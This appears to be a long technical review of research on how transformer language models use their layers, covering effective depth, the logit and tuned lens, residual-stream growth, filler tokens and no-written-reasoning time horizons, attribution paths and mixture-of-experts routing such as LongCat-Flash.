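A network can be short of weights and still have layers that contribute little to its output. Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, sends every token through 80 layers. If the prediction were fixed after 40 of them, the network would be fast on the depth-used reading. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for such a point in Llama 3.1 and in Qwen 3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They found a clear change halfway through the Llama models, but the layers after it still affect the answer substantially.

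### How to measure what a layer does

The simplest measure is the size of a layer's contribution. Each layer adds a vector to the residual stream, so if the stream has length 10 and the layer adds a vector of length 2, its relative contribution is 0.2. The angle between the added vector and the stream roughly indicates what the addition does. A vector at right angles to the stream adds something new, an opposite one erases something, and one in the same direction strengthens what is already there. Csordás and colleagues warn that superposition makes this interpretation less certain, and that a layer can erase one feature while writing another.

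The size of a layer's addition doesn't show whether later layers use it. To test this, the researchers ran each text twice, skipped one layer the second time, and compared what every later layer added in the two runs. Suppose layer 50 normally adds the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, but adds (3, 1) when layer 20 is skipped. The difference has length 3, so skipping layer 20 changed layer 50's contribution by 60 per cent. The network's effective depth is the number of layers that later computation builds on in this way.

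The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, decodes the residual stream before the last layer. For example, it takes the stream after layer 30 and applies the normalisation and table of weights that the network normally uses only after its last layer. This gives a probability for every token, as if the network had stopped at layer 30. Researchers can then measure how far these probabilities are from the final ones, or how many of the five most likely tokens are the same.

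### The change halfway through Llama 3.1 70B

Most of the results come from ten random problems in GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems for schoolchildren. In the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, the layers' relative contributions stay fairly steady. Near the middle they drop sharply, especially for attention, and they rise again only in the last few layers. At about the midpoint, the layers also change from mostly erasing what is in the residual stream to strengthening it, and the logit lens shows the prediction starting to approach its final form.

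Skipping a layer in the second half also has much less effect on the layers after it. The researchers recorded the largest effect over all tokens and problems because a late layer might matter only occasionally. The low values therefore mean that none of the ten problems produced a large effect.

Another version of the test skipped a layer only for tokens up to a random position and measured the change at later tokens. Except for a few near the top, layers in the second half had almost no effect on those later tokens. This is partly because a later token can use layer 70's output only in layers 71 to 80. But it can use layer 45's output in 35 layers, and skipping layers around there also made little difference. The second half therefore seems to compute little that later tokens reuse.

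For the current token, however, Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a late layer changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one. The late layers work mostly independently of one another, but they are important to the prediction, so a network with an effective depth of 40 layers can't simply stop at layer 40.

Layers that don't build on one another could in principle form a longer chain, which could be used for a search that needs many steps in a row. But their weights already help improve the prediction, so a search in those layers would displace some of that work.

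The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern, and the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3 showed a weaker one. Qwen 3 32B was an exception, so the halfway point is not a general property of transformers. All its layers made substantial contributions, and its early layers seemed to gather information without building on what earlier tokens' layers had computed. Around layer 40 of 64, the model began to combine this information across tokens, mostly in a single layer.

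### Harder problems and harder tokens

If a network spent more layers on harder problems, it would behave somewhat like a program that stops early on easy ones. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. If four layers have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is

(1 × 4 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 1) / 10 = 2.

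With the effects in reverse order, the score is 3. The test used 20 random examples for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and for each number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of questions that require several facts in succession. The score didn't rise with difficulty or the number of steps.

They also replaced one token's residual stream at a chosen layer with an uninformative average, to test whether the rest of the computation still depended on that token. In an arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B depended on all the numbers until about the middle of the network and hardly at all after that. If it had worked through the calculation in order, the numbers for later steps should have stayed important into deeper layers. The Qwen 3 models used more layers, but the number of layers was again the same whichever step a token belonged to.

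Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that models use more depth for harder work. They studied GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with a tuned lens. The ordinary logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents information in the same directions as the last one. A tuned lens first applies a correction to the residual stream h after layer l,

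Aₗh + bₗ,

where researchers train the table Aₗ and the vector bₗ to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the final ones.

With this lens, words such as "the" and "a" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 of 32 on average, in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. When Pythia-6.9B correctly recalled a fact with a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. The later tokens are easier to predict once the first is in the text.

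However, a network can predict the right token early without having finished computing. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with about a third of the time after the last layer. Later layers overturned almost 80 per cent of these early predictions. If the network starts from "the" on nearly every text, it will appear to settle early whenever "the" is right. Gupta and colleagues found the same ordering when they recorded the last layer at which a token rose to the top, rather than the first layer, but a default that is never overturned would still appear to settle early by that measure. The difference between the tokens of a fact is better evidence, because tokens like "City" aren't default guesses.

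The two studies also measured different things. Csordás and colleagues tested whether harder problems shift the layers that affect later tokens, while Gupta and colleagues looked at which layer the current token becomes the top prediction. The results are compatible, because a model could process every maths problem with the same layers and still arrive at a predictable word at an earlier layer than an unpredictable one. The evidence that effort depends on difficulty is about single tokens, not the number of reasoning steps in a problem.

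The two accounts differ more directly on the second half of the network. Csordás and colleagues describe it as refining the probabilities, which suggests that the important decisions have already been made. In Gupta and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, the valid answers reached the top of the ranking in the first half, but their order kept changing in the later layers. For Pythia-6.9B on a sentiment task, "positive" was the leading answer on average until the last layer. The refinement that Csordás and colleagues describe can therefore include choosing between opposite answers.

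This two-stage pattern looks a little like search, with candidates first and a selection afterwards. Gupta and colleagues confirmed the stages by copying the residual stream from a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied it at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a late layer. The experiment shows when the set of possible answers is fixed. However, the candidates come from the prompt, and the experiment doesn't show whether the network evaluates each one or picks one by a direct rule.

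### Larger models and models trained to reason

Csordás and colleagues tested whether a deeper model computes anything new by comparing two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 28 layers and one with 48. For each of the roughly 1,340 pairs of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. If the larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, no layer of the smaller model should predict those layers well. Instead, layers at the same relative position matched best, so layer 14 of 28 corresponds roughly to layer 24 of 48. The larger model seems to carry out much the same process in smaller steps.

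This result comes from one pair of models, and a linear map can predict most of a vector while missing a small part that matters. The researchers also found that depth predicted performance across 132 open models, even after they accounted for width, which suggests that extra layers help whether or not they do anything new.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied similar methods to Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and turned them into numbers. They marked the layer at which contributions change from erasing to strengthening, the layer at which the logit lens's distance from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the layer at which more than 30 per cent of the top five tokens match. For the 64-layer Qwen 2.5 32B, these points came at the following shares of the network's depth:

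| Task | Contributions start to strengthen | Distance from the final prediction halves | Top five tokens start to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 69% | 95% | 97% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 73% | 91% | 94% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 73% | 94% | 95% |

The results depend far more on the measure than on the task. By the first measure, the last quarter of the network seems to be refining an answer, while by the other two, the answer barely appears before the last few layers. Part of this gap probably comes from the ordinary logit lens, which can miss an answer that a middle layer represents in different directions from the final layer. But these figures don't support the idea that the answer is ready halfway through the network.

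Like Csordás and colleagues, Hu and colleagues conclude that task difficulty has little effect. On their first measure, the change came only three or four layers later on competition maths than on HellaSwag in five of the six models with 14 or 32 billion parameters, and at the same layer in the sixth. The distance measure moved one or two layers later in the 14B models but one or two layers earlier in the 32B models, so this isn't good evidence that harder tasks use more depth.

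In larger models, the change came after more layers, but not clearly after a larger share of them. On HellaSwag, the share was 61 per cent in the 1.5B and 7B base models, 58 per cent in the 14B and 69 per cent in the 32B. Training on long chains of thought made no consistent difference either. Hu and colleagues compared the Qwen models with versions that DeepSeek had trained to reproduce the written reasoning of its R1 model. On competition maths, this training left the change at the same layer in the 14B and 32B models. The better reasoning therefore seems to come from running more forward passes, not from using more layers in each one.

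Hu and colleagues say their measures are somewhat unstable. In the smallest R1-trained model, the distance measure put the change at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layer 20 or later on the other two tasks. A difference of a few layers between two models should therefore be given little weight.

### The loss doesn't reward an early answer

Ordinary language-model training computes the loss only from the probabilities after the last layer. If one network gives the right token a probability of 90 per cent from layer 20 onwards, and another reaches 90 per cent only at layer 80, both have a loss of 0.105 on that token. If the first network used its remaining layers to raise the probability to 95 per cent, its loss would fall to 0.051. Training therefore rewards using the spare layers to improve the prediction, but not settling early. Developers can change this by training with early exits, which adds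 a loss at intermediate layers.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) suggests how layers that don't build on one another can still be useful. It finds that the loss of language models falls in inverse proportion to depth, and attributes this to similar layers averaging out their errors. The average of 20 independent, equally inaccurate estimates has a twentieth of the squared error of one, and the average of 40 has a fortieth, so each extra layer still helps, but less than the one before.

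What the loss covers may also affect how a network uses its depth. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic problems. When the loss covered both questions and answers, the network left much of its second half unused for the calculation. When it covered only the answers, the network used more of its layers. The researchers' explanation is that random questions are hard to predict, and matching their probabilities takes capacity that could have gone into the answers. On multiplications and divisions longer than those in training, accuracy was 41 per cent with the questions in the loss and 48 per cent without them.

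All the networks trained from scratch also processed later steps of a calculation in deeper layers, but Llama 3.2 3B mostly didn't, even after further training on the same kind of problem. The researchers inspected only a handful of examples. The difference suggests that a transformer can learn to use depth according to the structure of a problem, and that training on ordinary text encourages this less.

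### A growing residual stream

If the loss doesn't favour early answers, the late layers may be weak because of pre-layer normalisation, the standard design in which a layer rescales its input before computing but adds its output to the residual stream unscaled. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation of why this weakens later layers. If each layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the squared lengths add up, so after L layers the stream has a length of about √L. After four layers the length is 2, and adding another vector of length 1 at right angles turns the stream by 27 degrees. After 64 layers the length is 8, and adding the same vector turns it by only 7 degrees.

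A late layer can make up for this by adding a longer vector, but Csordás and colleagues point out that doing so may require larger weights, which weight decay discourages. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found by measurement that the residual stream grows substantially with depth, while the vectors that the attention and feed-forward blocks add to it grow only moderately.

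Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that this growth makes deep layers pass on their input almost unchanged. Their best evidence comes from two 130-million-parameter models that differ only in normalisation. With pre-layer normalisation, the deep layers were similar to one another and removing one did little harm. With post-layer normalisation, which rescales the stream after each addition, the early layers were similar to one another instead, and the deep layers mattered more. In the paper's main comparison at this size, the two designs had almost the same perplexity (a measure of prediction error derived from the loss, where lower is better), at 26.73 and 26.95. The architecture can therefore lead two networks that predict about equally well to use their depth in opposite ways, which is a bias beyond the loss.

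Sun and colleagues then divided the normalised input of layer l by √l to limit the growth in output variance. In the last layer of the small model, this kept the variance to about 25 during training, compared with 175 without the change. It also lowered the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2.69 to 2.50 for the same amount of training. If pressure from the loss had made the late layers weak, making them stronger shouldn't have improved the loss.

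It is less certain that the improvement came from better use of depth. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested the same scaling and didn't find that it made later layers more influential. Its models used their later layers more when they started as shallow networks and gained layers during training. Changes to the residual stream also seem to help. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), standard pre-normalised networks stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, while a design with a wider stream kept improving. *DepthBench* (2026) found that three designs with modified residual connections kept their deep layers distinct, while the deep layers of the other designs became increasingly alike.

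### Short paths carry most of the gradient

An older explanation concerns the gradient, which the optimiser uses to adjust each weight. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) studied image classifiers in which each block adds its output to a running vector, as in a transformer. The gradient can go through each block or around it, so three blocks give 2³ = 8 paths. One path avoids every block, three go through one block, three through two, and one through all three.

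A network with 54 blocks has 2⁵⁴ paths, and more than 95 per cent of them go through 19 to 35 blocks. But the gradient along a path shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks in the path, and almost all of the total gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45 per cent of all paths. Veit and colleagues also trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so that training used mostly short paths. Its error rate was 5.96 per cent, compared with 6.10 per cent for the full network, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

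If the same holds for language models, training more easily improves computations with few dependent steps. This would be a bias towards short chains separate from the loss, and it could disfavour a search with many rounds. It doesn't favour early answers, because a short path can go through any layers. A path that skips the first 50 blocks and passes through the last four has only four steps but produces its result at the end. Short-path gradients are therefore more relevant to the serial-depth reading than to the depth-used reading. The evidence for them comes from image classifiers that are a decade old.

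### How depth use changes during training

Public checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, show how these patterns develop. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026) measured how much neighbouring layers depend on one another in five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B. If layer 6 would add 3 to some quantity without layer 5 but adds 5 with it, the interaction is 2, or 0.4 of what layer 6 actually adds. For larger groups, the calculation subtracts everything that smaller groups of the same layers can explain.

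In Pythia-6.9B, the average interaction between two neighbouring layers rose from 0.30 at the start of training to 0.54 at the last checkpoint. For groups of six layers, it rose from 0.02 to 1.40, which is possible because the measure isn't a share. These interactions affect the output. Removing the three-layer interaction at one point in Pythia-6.9B multiplied perplexity by 809, while removing a random vector of the same length only doubled it. In Amber-7B, removing the interaction multiplied perplexity by only 1.8, and removing the random vector multiplied it by 1.05.

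Training thus makes layers more dependent on one another, which is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for short chains. But Pythia starts with random weights, so its layers initially have nothing useful to pass on, and almost any learning would increase the dependence. In Pythia-410M the interactions became concentrated in the early-middle layers, which is consistent with the first half of the network building on its own results. Kim and Lim measured only interactions between neighbouring layers, so they can't rule out dependence between distant ones.

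Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how often skipping each layer changed the top prediction in five models from the OLMo-2, SmolLM2 and Pythia families. They did this at five checkpoints between about 10 and 100 per cent of training. The ranking of the layers stayed broadly the same, with a median correlation of 0.675 between the first checkpoint and the last, so much of the pattern was already present after about a tenth of training.

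If training moved answers into earlier layers, skipping a late layer should matter less as training continued. Tao and colleagues found that the average effect of skipping a layer rose in eight of eleven combinations of model and type of text. It fell only in OLMo-2 7B, from 14.6 to 13.1 per cent on general text, with the largest drop near the front of the network. In most of the combinations, the largest changes were in the first third of the layers.

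*Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) found that the last layer changes the residual stream disproportionately, and that this jump grows with the number of training updates in Pythia and OLMo models. Of two small models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, the one trained in 20,000 updates had a jump score of 1.93 and the one trained in 200,000 had a score of 7.24. A preference for early answers would have made the jump shrink with more updates.

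## GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 without written reasoning: measuring how much computation a behaviour uses

To gauge how much computation an answer uses, researchers have tested how hard a question a model can answer without written reasoning, whether extra room helps it, and how much of the network the answer depends on. Counting operations wouldn't distinguish between answers, since every pass over a text of a given length takes the same number. Averages over layers can't show whether heuristics need less computation than search, because that claim is about particular answers.

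### How hard a question fits into a pass

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from reasoning in writing before they answered. The main results come from questions with short answers, so a model had only a few forward passes to produce each answer.

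The researchers rated each question's difficulty in two ways. The first was the average time people need to answer it with pencil, paper and a calculator. They had measured times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others and used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. The second was the number of reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing, needs to answer it. They gave o3-mini eight attempts at each question and used the token count of the shortest successful one. They dropped questions that o3-mini never solved.

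They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, which falls smoothly as questions get harder. One way to write it is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time people need, b determines how steeply the curve falls, and h is the model's time horizon, the length of question it gets right half the time. With b = 1 and a horizon of 3 minutes, a model answers 75 per cent of one-minute questions and 20 per cent of twelve-minute ones.

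GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes, or about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. Across the models, the horizon in human time doubled every 373 days (95 per cent confidence interval 167 to 691), and the horizon in tokens doubled every 437 days (341 to 571). Using only the questions with measured human times hardly changed the doubling time for human time, at 349 days, but widened its interval to between 166 and 1,883 days. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach about 25 minutes by 2030. However, nearly all the questions in the main fit that take people more than half an hour come from a single benchmark, so there is little evidence about questions that long.

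Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the study, had found something similar for mathematics alone. His post *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 3.5 minutes, with the horizon doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long people would need to solve the problems.

### What the horizon doesn't measure

A time horizon describes the difficulty of the questions a model can answer in a few passes, not the operations it uses to answer them. The horizon could grow because newer models have more layers, use the same layers better or know more. Ward and colleagues treat their figures as a lower limit on what models can do without visible reasoning, since a model trained to reason in writing may do worse when it must answer immediately.

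The time a person takes on a task is a poor guide to how much computation a network needs for it. A person may take several minutes to find the duplicate in a list of 500 names, but attention can do this in a single layer. The token scale can give a hard question a low rating because o3-mini may guess the answer. If it guessed on a question with four possible answers, at least one of its eight attempts would be right 90 per cent of the time.

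Recall can also inflate the horizon. Suppose a model with a true horizon of 3 minutes and b = 1 has memorised a fifth of the answers at every level of difficulty. Its success rate then falls to 50 per cent at 5 minutes instead of 3, even though it can't work out any more answers than before. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their benchmarks include factual recall, but they also used many questions that mostly require reasoning.

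Greenblatt found an extreme case while looking for test problems for *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). On well-known collections of competition mathematics, Opus 4.5 answered 80 to 90 per cent of the problems without written reasoning, and its success rate was unrelated to their difficulty. A model working out the answers should have done worse on the harder problems. He concluded that the problems were probably in its training data, so he assembled 907 mostly easy problems from less familiar sources.

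### Extra tokens that mean nothing

Greenblatt used these problems to test whether a model can use extra computation. He made it answer immediately, but in some runs he put filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the problem and the answer. In others, he repeated the problem several times. He also tested the model on generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations.

| Model | Problems | Nothing added | Filler | Repeated problem |
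|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Competition | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Competition | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Arithmetic | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4 | Competition | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4 | Arithmetic | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |

The content of the filler made little difference to Opus 4.5. Dots raised its score on the competition problems to 50 per cent, and 300 words of meaningless Latin raised it to 51. One reader suggested that the model might just be reacting to being told it would have extra space to process the problem. Greenblatt therefore kept that statement in the prompt but removed the filler, and the model scored 45.8 per cent. With the filler but without the statement, it scored 50.4 per cent, so the improvement came from the filler tokens themselves.

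Filler tokens add work in parallel because each has its own residual stream passing through every layer. If a problem takes 100 tokens, counting to 300 roughly quadruples the model's computation before it answers. But the answer can't use more layers in sequence than before, because these tokens are fixed in advance and so can't carry results from late layers back to early ones, as a written chain of thought does. The longest unreadable path, which Sheffield and colleagues use to compare architectures, therefore hardly grows.

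*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves a general version of this for a slightly idealised transformer. Padding tokens allow more parallel computation, but only repeating layers adds serial steps. With a fixed number of layers and enough padding, such a transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, a class solvable by circuits of fixed depth. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) likewise concludes that such tokens add parallel computation but no serial steps.

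Width can be enough for a large search. Suppose the task is to find three numbers in a list of 20 that add up to zero. There are 20³ = 8,000 ordered triples, allowing repeats, so 8,000 filler tokens could each check one triple in the same layers. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers on problems where filler tokens can check combinations this way. The networks learned to solve the problems perfectly with filler but couldn't without it. They needed special training to use filler, whereas Opus 4.5 benefits from it without any.

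### What happens at the filler positions

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The logit lens showed the first number mostly at early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

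Another task was to solve a chain of equations, such as "ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" The model has to get from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and then 164. Twenty-five dots helped even on this serial task, and with the best amount of filler DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31 to 61 per cent. Without dots, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, with later values in deeper layers, while adding dots spread them across positions but kept the same order of depth. The extra positions thus help without making the chain any longer, perhaps because one residual stream no longer has to hold all the values.

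To test whether the answer depends on this information, the researchers replaced what attention reads at the dots with the corresponding data from a run on a different question. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13 per cent of cases. The dots therefore contribute to the answer, although the low rate of complete swaps suggests that the model also uses other information.

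Filler can also raise a model's score without adding computation about the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. Counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's arithmetic score from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent, much as in Greenblatt's test. It had no effect on Qwen3-235B's score, and GPT-5.5 already scored 99.8 per cent without it. But in one multiplication test, some filler helped Qwen3-235B even when the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to the question. Those positions couldn't have computed anything about the problem, so they must have helped in some other way, for example by changing how attention was distributed.

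The type of filler can also matter more than it did for Opus 4.5. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), more than 64 padding tokens severely lowered the scores of all but one of the models tested. A filler experiment therefore needs checks like those of Brauer and colleagues before we can treat the gain as a measure of computation.

Where those checks succeed, they show that the model had a method for some problems it got wrong but didn't have enough computation to carry it out. The standard training objective doesn't penalise using extra positions, and capable models use them when they help. This is hard to reconcile with a general preference for using as little computation as possible. The use of extra positions doesn't show how much of a pass the model uses on problems it can already solve, because its scores on those problems can't improve.

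### The layer at which a prediction settles

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for single tokens. They apply the logit lens at every layer and calculate how far the resulting probabilities are from the final ones. For this they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. They call it a "deep-thinking token" if it settles in about the last 15 per cent of the layers, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer network.

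In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, words such as "and" and "is" often settled early, while results after an equals sign settled late. The answer "13" settled earlier once the model had written it, presumably because repeating a result takes less computation than finding it.

Chen and colleagues then sampled 25 written solutions to each problem from eight model variants on four benchmarks. They sorted the solutions into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens and compared the groups' accuracy. The correlation between this share and accuracy averaged 0.687 and was negative in only two of 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The average correlation between solution length and accuracy was −0.594. But each correlation rests on five points, and the correlation for Qwen3-30B-Thinking was −0.657 on one set of competition problems and 0.855 on another.

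The threshold is also loose. Suppose a middle layer gives one candidate token 80 per cent and another 20, while the last layer gives them 10 and 90. The divergence is about 0.4 in bits and lower in nats, so the token counts as settled even though later layers reverse the prediction. It would still count as settled if the probabilities then moved further from the last layer's, because the measure uses the smallest divergence so far.

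The measure can also miss computation that the network does for later tokens. In a row of dots, the next token is usually another dot, which is easy to predict. The measure could therefore show an early prediction at a position where the network is retrieving the atomic number of tungsten for later use. It could also overstate the computation behind an easy answer if a late layer produces that answer with a simple heuristic.

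### The length of a causal path

A more direct approach is to trace how one part of a network affects another. *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025) replaces the feed-forward blocks with a component trained to imitate them, whose features are easier to interpret. It then draws an attribution graph, in which arrows connect the features active on a prompt to the features and outputs they influence. The number of arrows between the input and the answer could serve as a count of steps.

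But this count depends on how the replacement is designed. In an 18-layer model, the average path was 3.7 steps long when each layer had its own replacement features, and 2.3 when a feature could write directly to all later layers. The second design shortens a path by combining several layers that pass on the same feature into one step, although the original network did the same computation in both cases.

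Leaving out weak connections can also remove computational steps. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) checks each step of a model's written reasoning by building a graph, working backwards from the output along the strongest connections. A search that spreads its comparisons over hundreds of weak connections might mostly disappear from such a graph. It would then look smaller than a heuristic that depends on one strong feature, which would show up clearly.

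### The smallest part that preserves an answer

Researchers can also remove parts of a network until the answer changes. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) did this for facts such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue. They looked for a set of layers that had to process the tokens of the name for the model to answer "German". At the layers they skipped, they substituted the data for another person with a different mother tongue, such as Bill Gates.

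Across 2,000 prompts per model, the average path had about six steps in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and eight in Qwen3 8B, which has 36. These counts include the initial conversion of tokens into vectors as a step. The figures suggest that recalling a fact uses only a small part of the network.

However, in more than 80 per cent of cases the researchers also found a second path that gave the same answer. These second paths were longer, averaging 9.5 steps in Llama and 10.5 in Qwen, and ended much deeper in the network. Removing any layer from a path lost the answer, but a shorter path may exist because the search skipped as many layers as it could at each step and didn't try every combination. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the model uses the second path when nobody interferes. If it does, the first path understates what the model normally computes. The paths also cover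 only the tokens of the name, while the rest of the text still goes through every layer.

The result also depends on how much of the output must be reproduced. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) estimates which part of a model, at a given size, best reproduces the model's full output. A small part, mostly from the early layers, was enough to reproduce the most probable tokens. A researcher who requires only the same top answer will therefore find a smaller mechanism than one who requires the same probabilities, even though the training loss depends on the probabilities.

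### What a comparison of heuristics and search would need

To show that heuristics need less computation than search, researchers first have to know which of the two produced each answer. A small or shallow mechanism isn't necessarily a heuristic, because a network can evaluate many candidates in parallel within a few layers. It would be evidence of search if the network represented candidates separately, each with its own evaluation, and if researchers could change its choice by altering one of those evaluations.

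The two mechanisms also have to do the same job equally well. If a model used heuristics on easy questions and search on hard ones, search would appear to need more computation even if the difference came entirely from the questions. A fair test would compare networks with the same architecture and the same accuracy on the same inputs, including rare ones where a heuristic might fail.

Researchers then have to count the weights used across all the answers, not just those active on one. A heuristic may use far less of the network than a search does on any single answer, but thousands of separate heuristics can take up more weights than one general method, as with the ready-made policies in Hubinger's argument.

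Finally, the difference in computation between search and heuristics has to affect training. Researchers could test this by varying how many weights or layers the search needs, while keeping its accuracy the same, and checking whether networks learn heuristics more often as the search gets larger. If they don't, the difference doesn't affect training, however large it is by these measures.

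## LongCat-Flash and other sparse models: when fewer active parts save running time

On the sparsity reading, a computation with fewer active parts counts as faster. Having fewer active parts saves no time in a dense transformer, because ordinary hardware takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. It does save time in a mixture-of-experts model, which leaves most of its parameters out of each pass. Most such models leave out the same number on every token, but LongCat-Flash, a language model that the Chinese company Meituan released in 2025, uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion of its 560 billion parameters, depending on the token and its context.

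### How a router selects experts

The experts in a mixture-of-experts layer are feed-forward blocks, and the router is a table of weights that turns a token's vector x into one score per expert. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MoE++*, write the output of a standard layer as

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where the sum covers the k experts with the highest scores. Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its score after a softmax, which turns all the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the vectors have only two numbers:

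| Expert | Router score | After softmax | Expert's output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.64 | (1, 0) | (0.64, 0) |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.47) |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | not run | none |
| D | −1 | 0.03 | not run | none |

The layer's output is (0.64, 0.47). If the next token's scores select C and D, the layer uses different parameters but does the same amount of work. With 100 million parameters per expert, it stores 400 million and runs 200 million on every token, easy or hard. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about any fixed k. An ordinary mixture of experts is therefore still a fixed-compute network. It runs two experts even for a heuristic that needs only one, and a search that needs three has to spread over several layers.

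### Why developers spread the work

Left alone, training often sends most tokens to a few experts, and the others learn too little to be useful. Developers therefore add a penalty to the training loss. In Jin and colleagues' version for a standard layer, it is proportional to

Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that select expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router's softmax gives it. If the four experts in the example share the work equally, each has f = 0.5 and P = 0.25, and the sum is 0.5. If every token selects A and B, with average probabilities of 0.45 each, the sum is 0.9. Jin and colleagues multiply it by 0.01, so concentrating the work adds 0.004 to the loss.

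Some sparse models limit how many tokens an expert can process at once. When an expert is full, further tokens skip it and move on to the next block. Those tokens get less computation, but only because too many others were routed to the same expert.

Load balancing thus adds a term to the loss that penalises concentrating work in a few experts. It doesn't change the number of experts used per token, and it partly conflicts with the main objective. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) explains that predicting text well encourages experts to specialise, while the balancing term encourages an even spread of tokens across them. If the balancing term dominates, the router treats all tokens alike and specialisation disappears. Meituan recommends keeping the balancing term's gradient below about a tenth of the gradient from the prediction loss.

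### Experts that do nothing

Each of LongCat-Flash's 28 layers has 512 working experts and 256 "zero-computation experts", which return their input unchanged. The router selects 12 of these 768 experts for each token. If nine of the 12 are working experts, the layer does three quarters of the expert computation it would do if all 12 were.

The range of active parameters fits this design. Its ends differ by 12.7 billion, or about 1.06 billion for each of the 12 places. A token at the lower end uses no working expert in any layer but, like every token, still goes through attention and some ordinary feed-forward blocks. At two operations per parameter, a token takes about 37 billion operations at the lower end and about 63 billion at the upper end, not counting the comparisons between tokens in attention.

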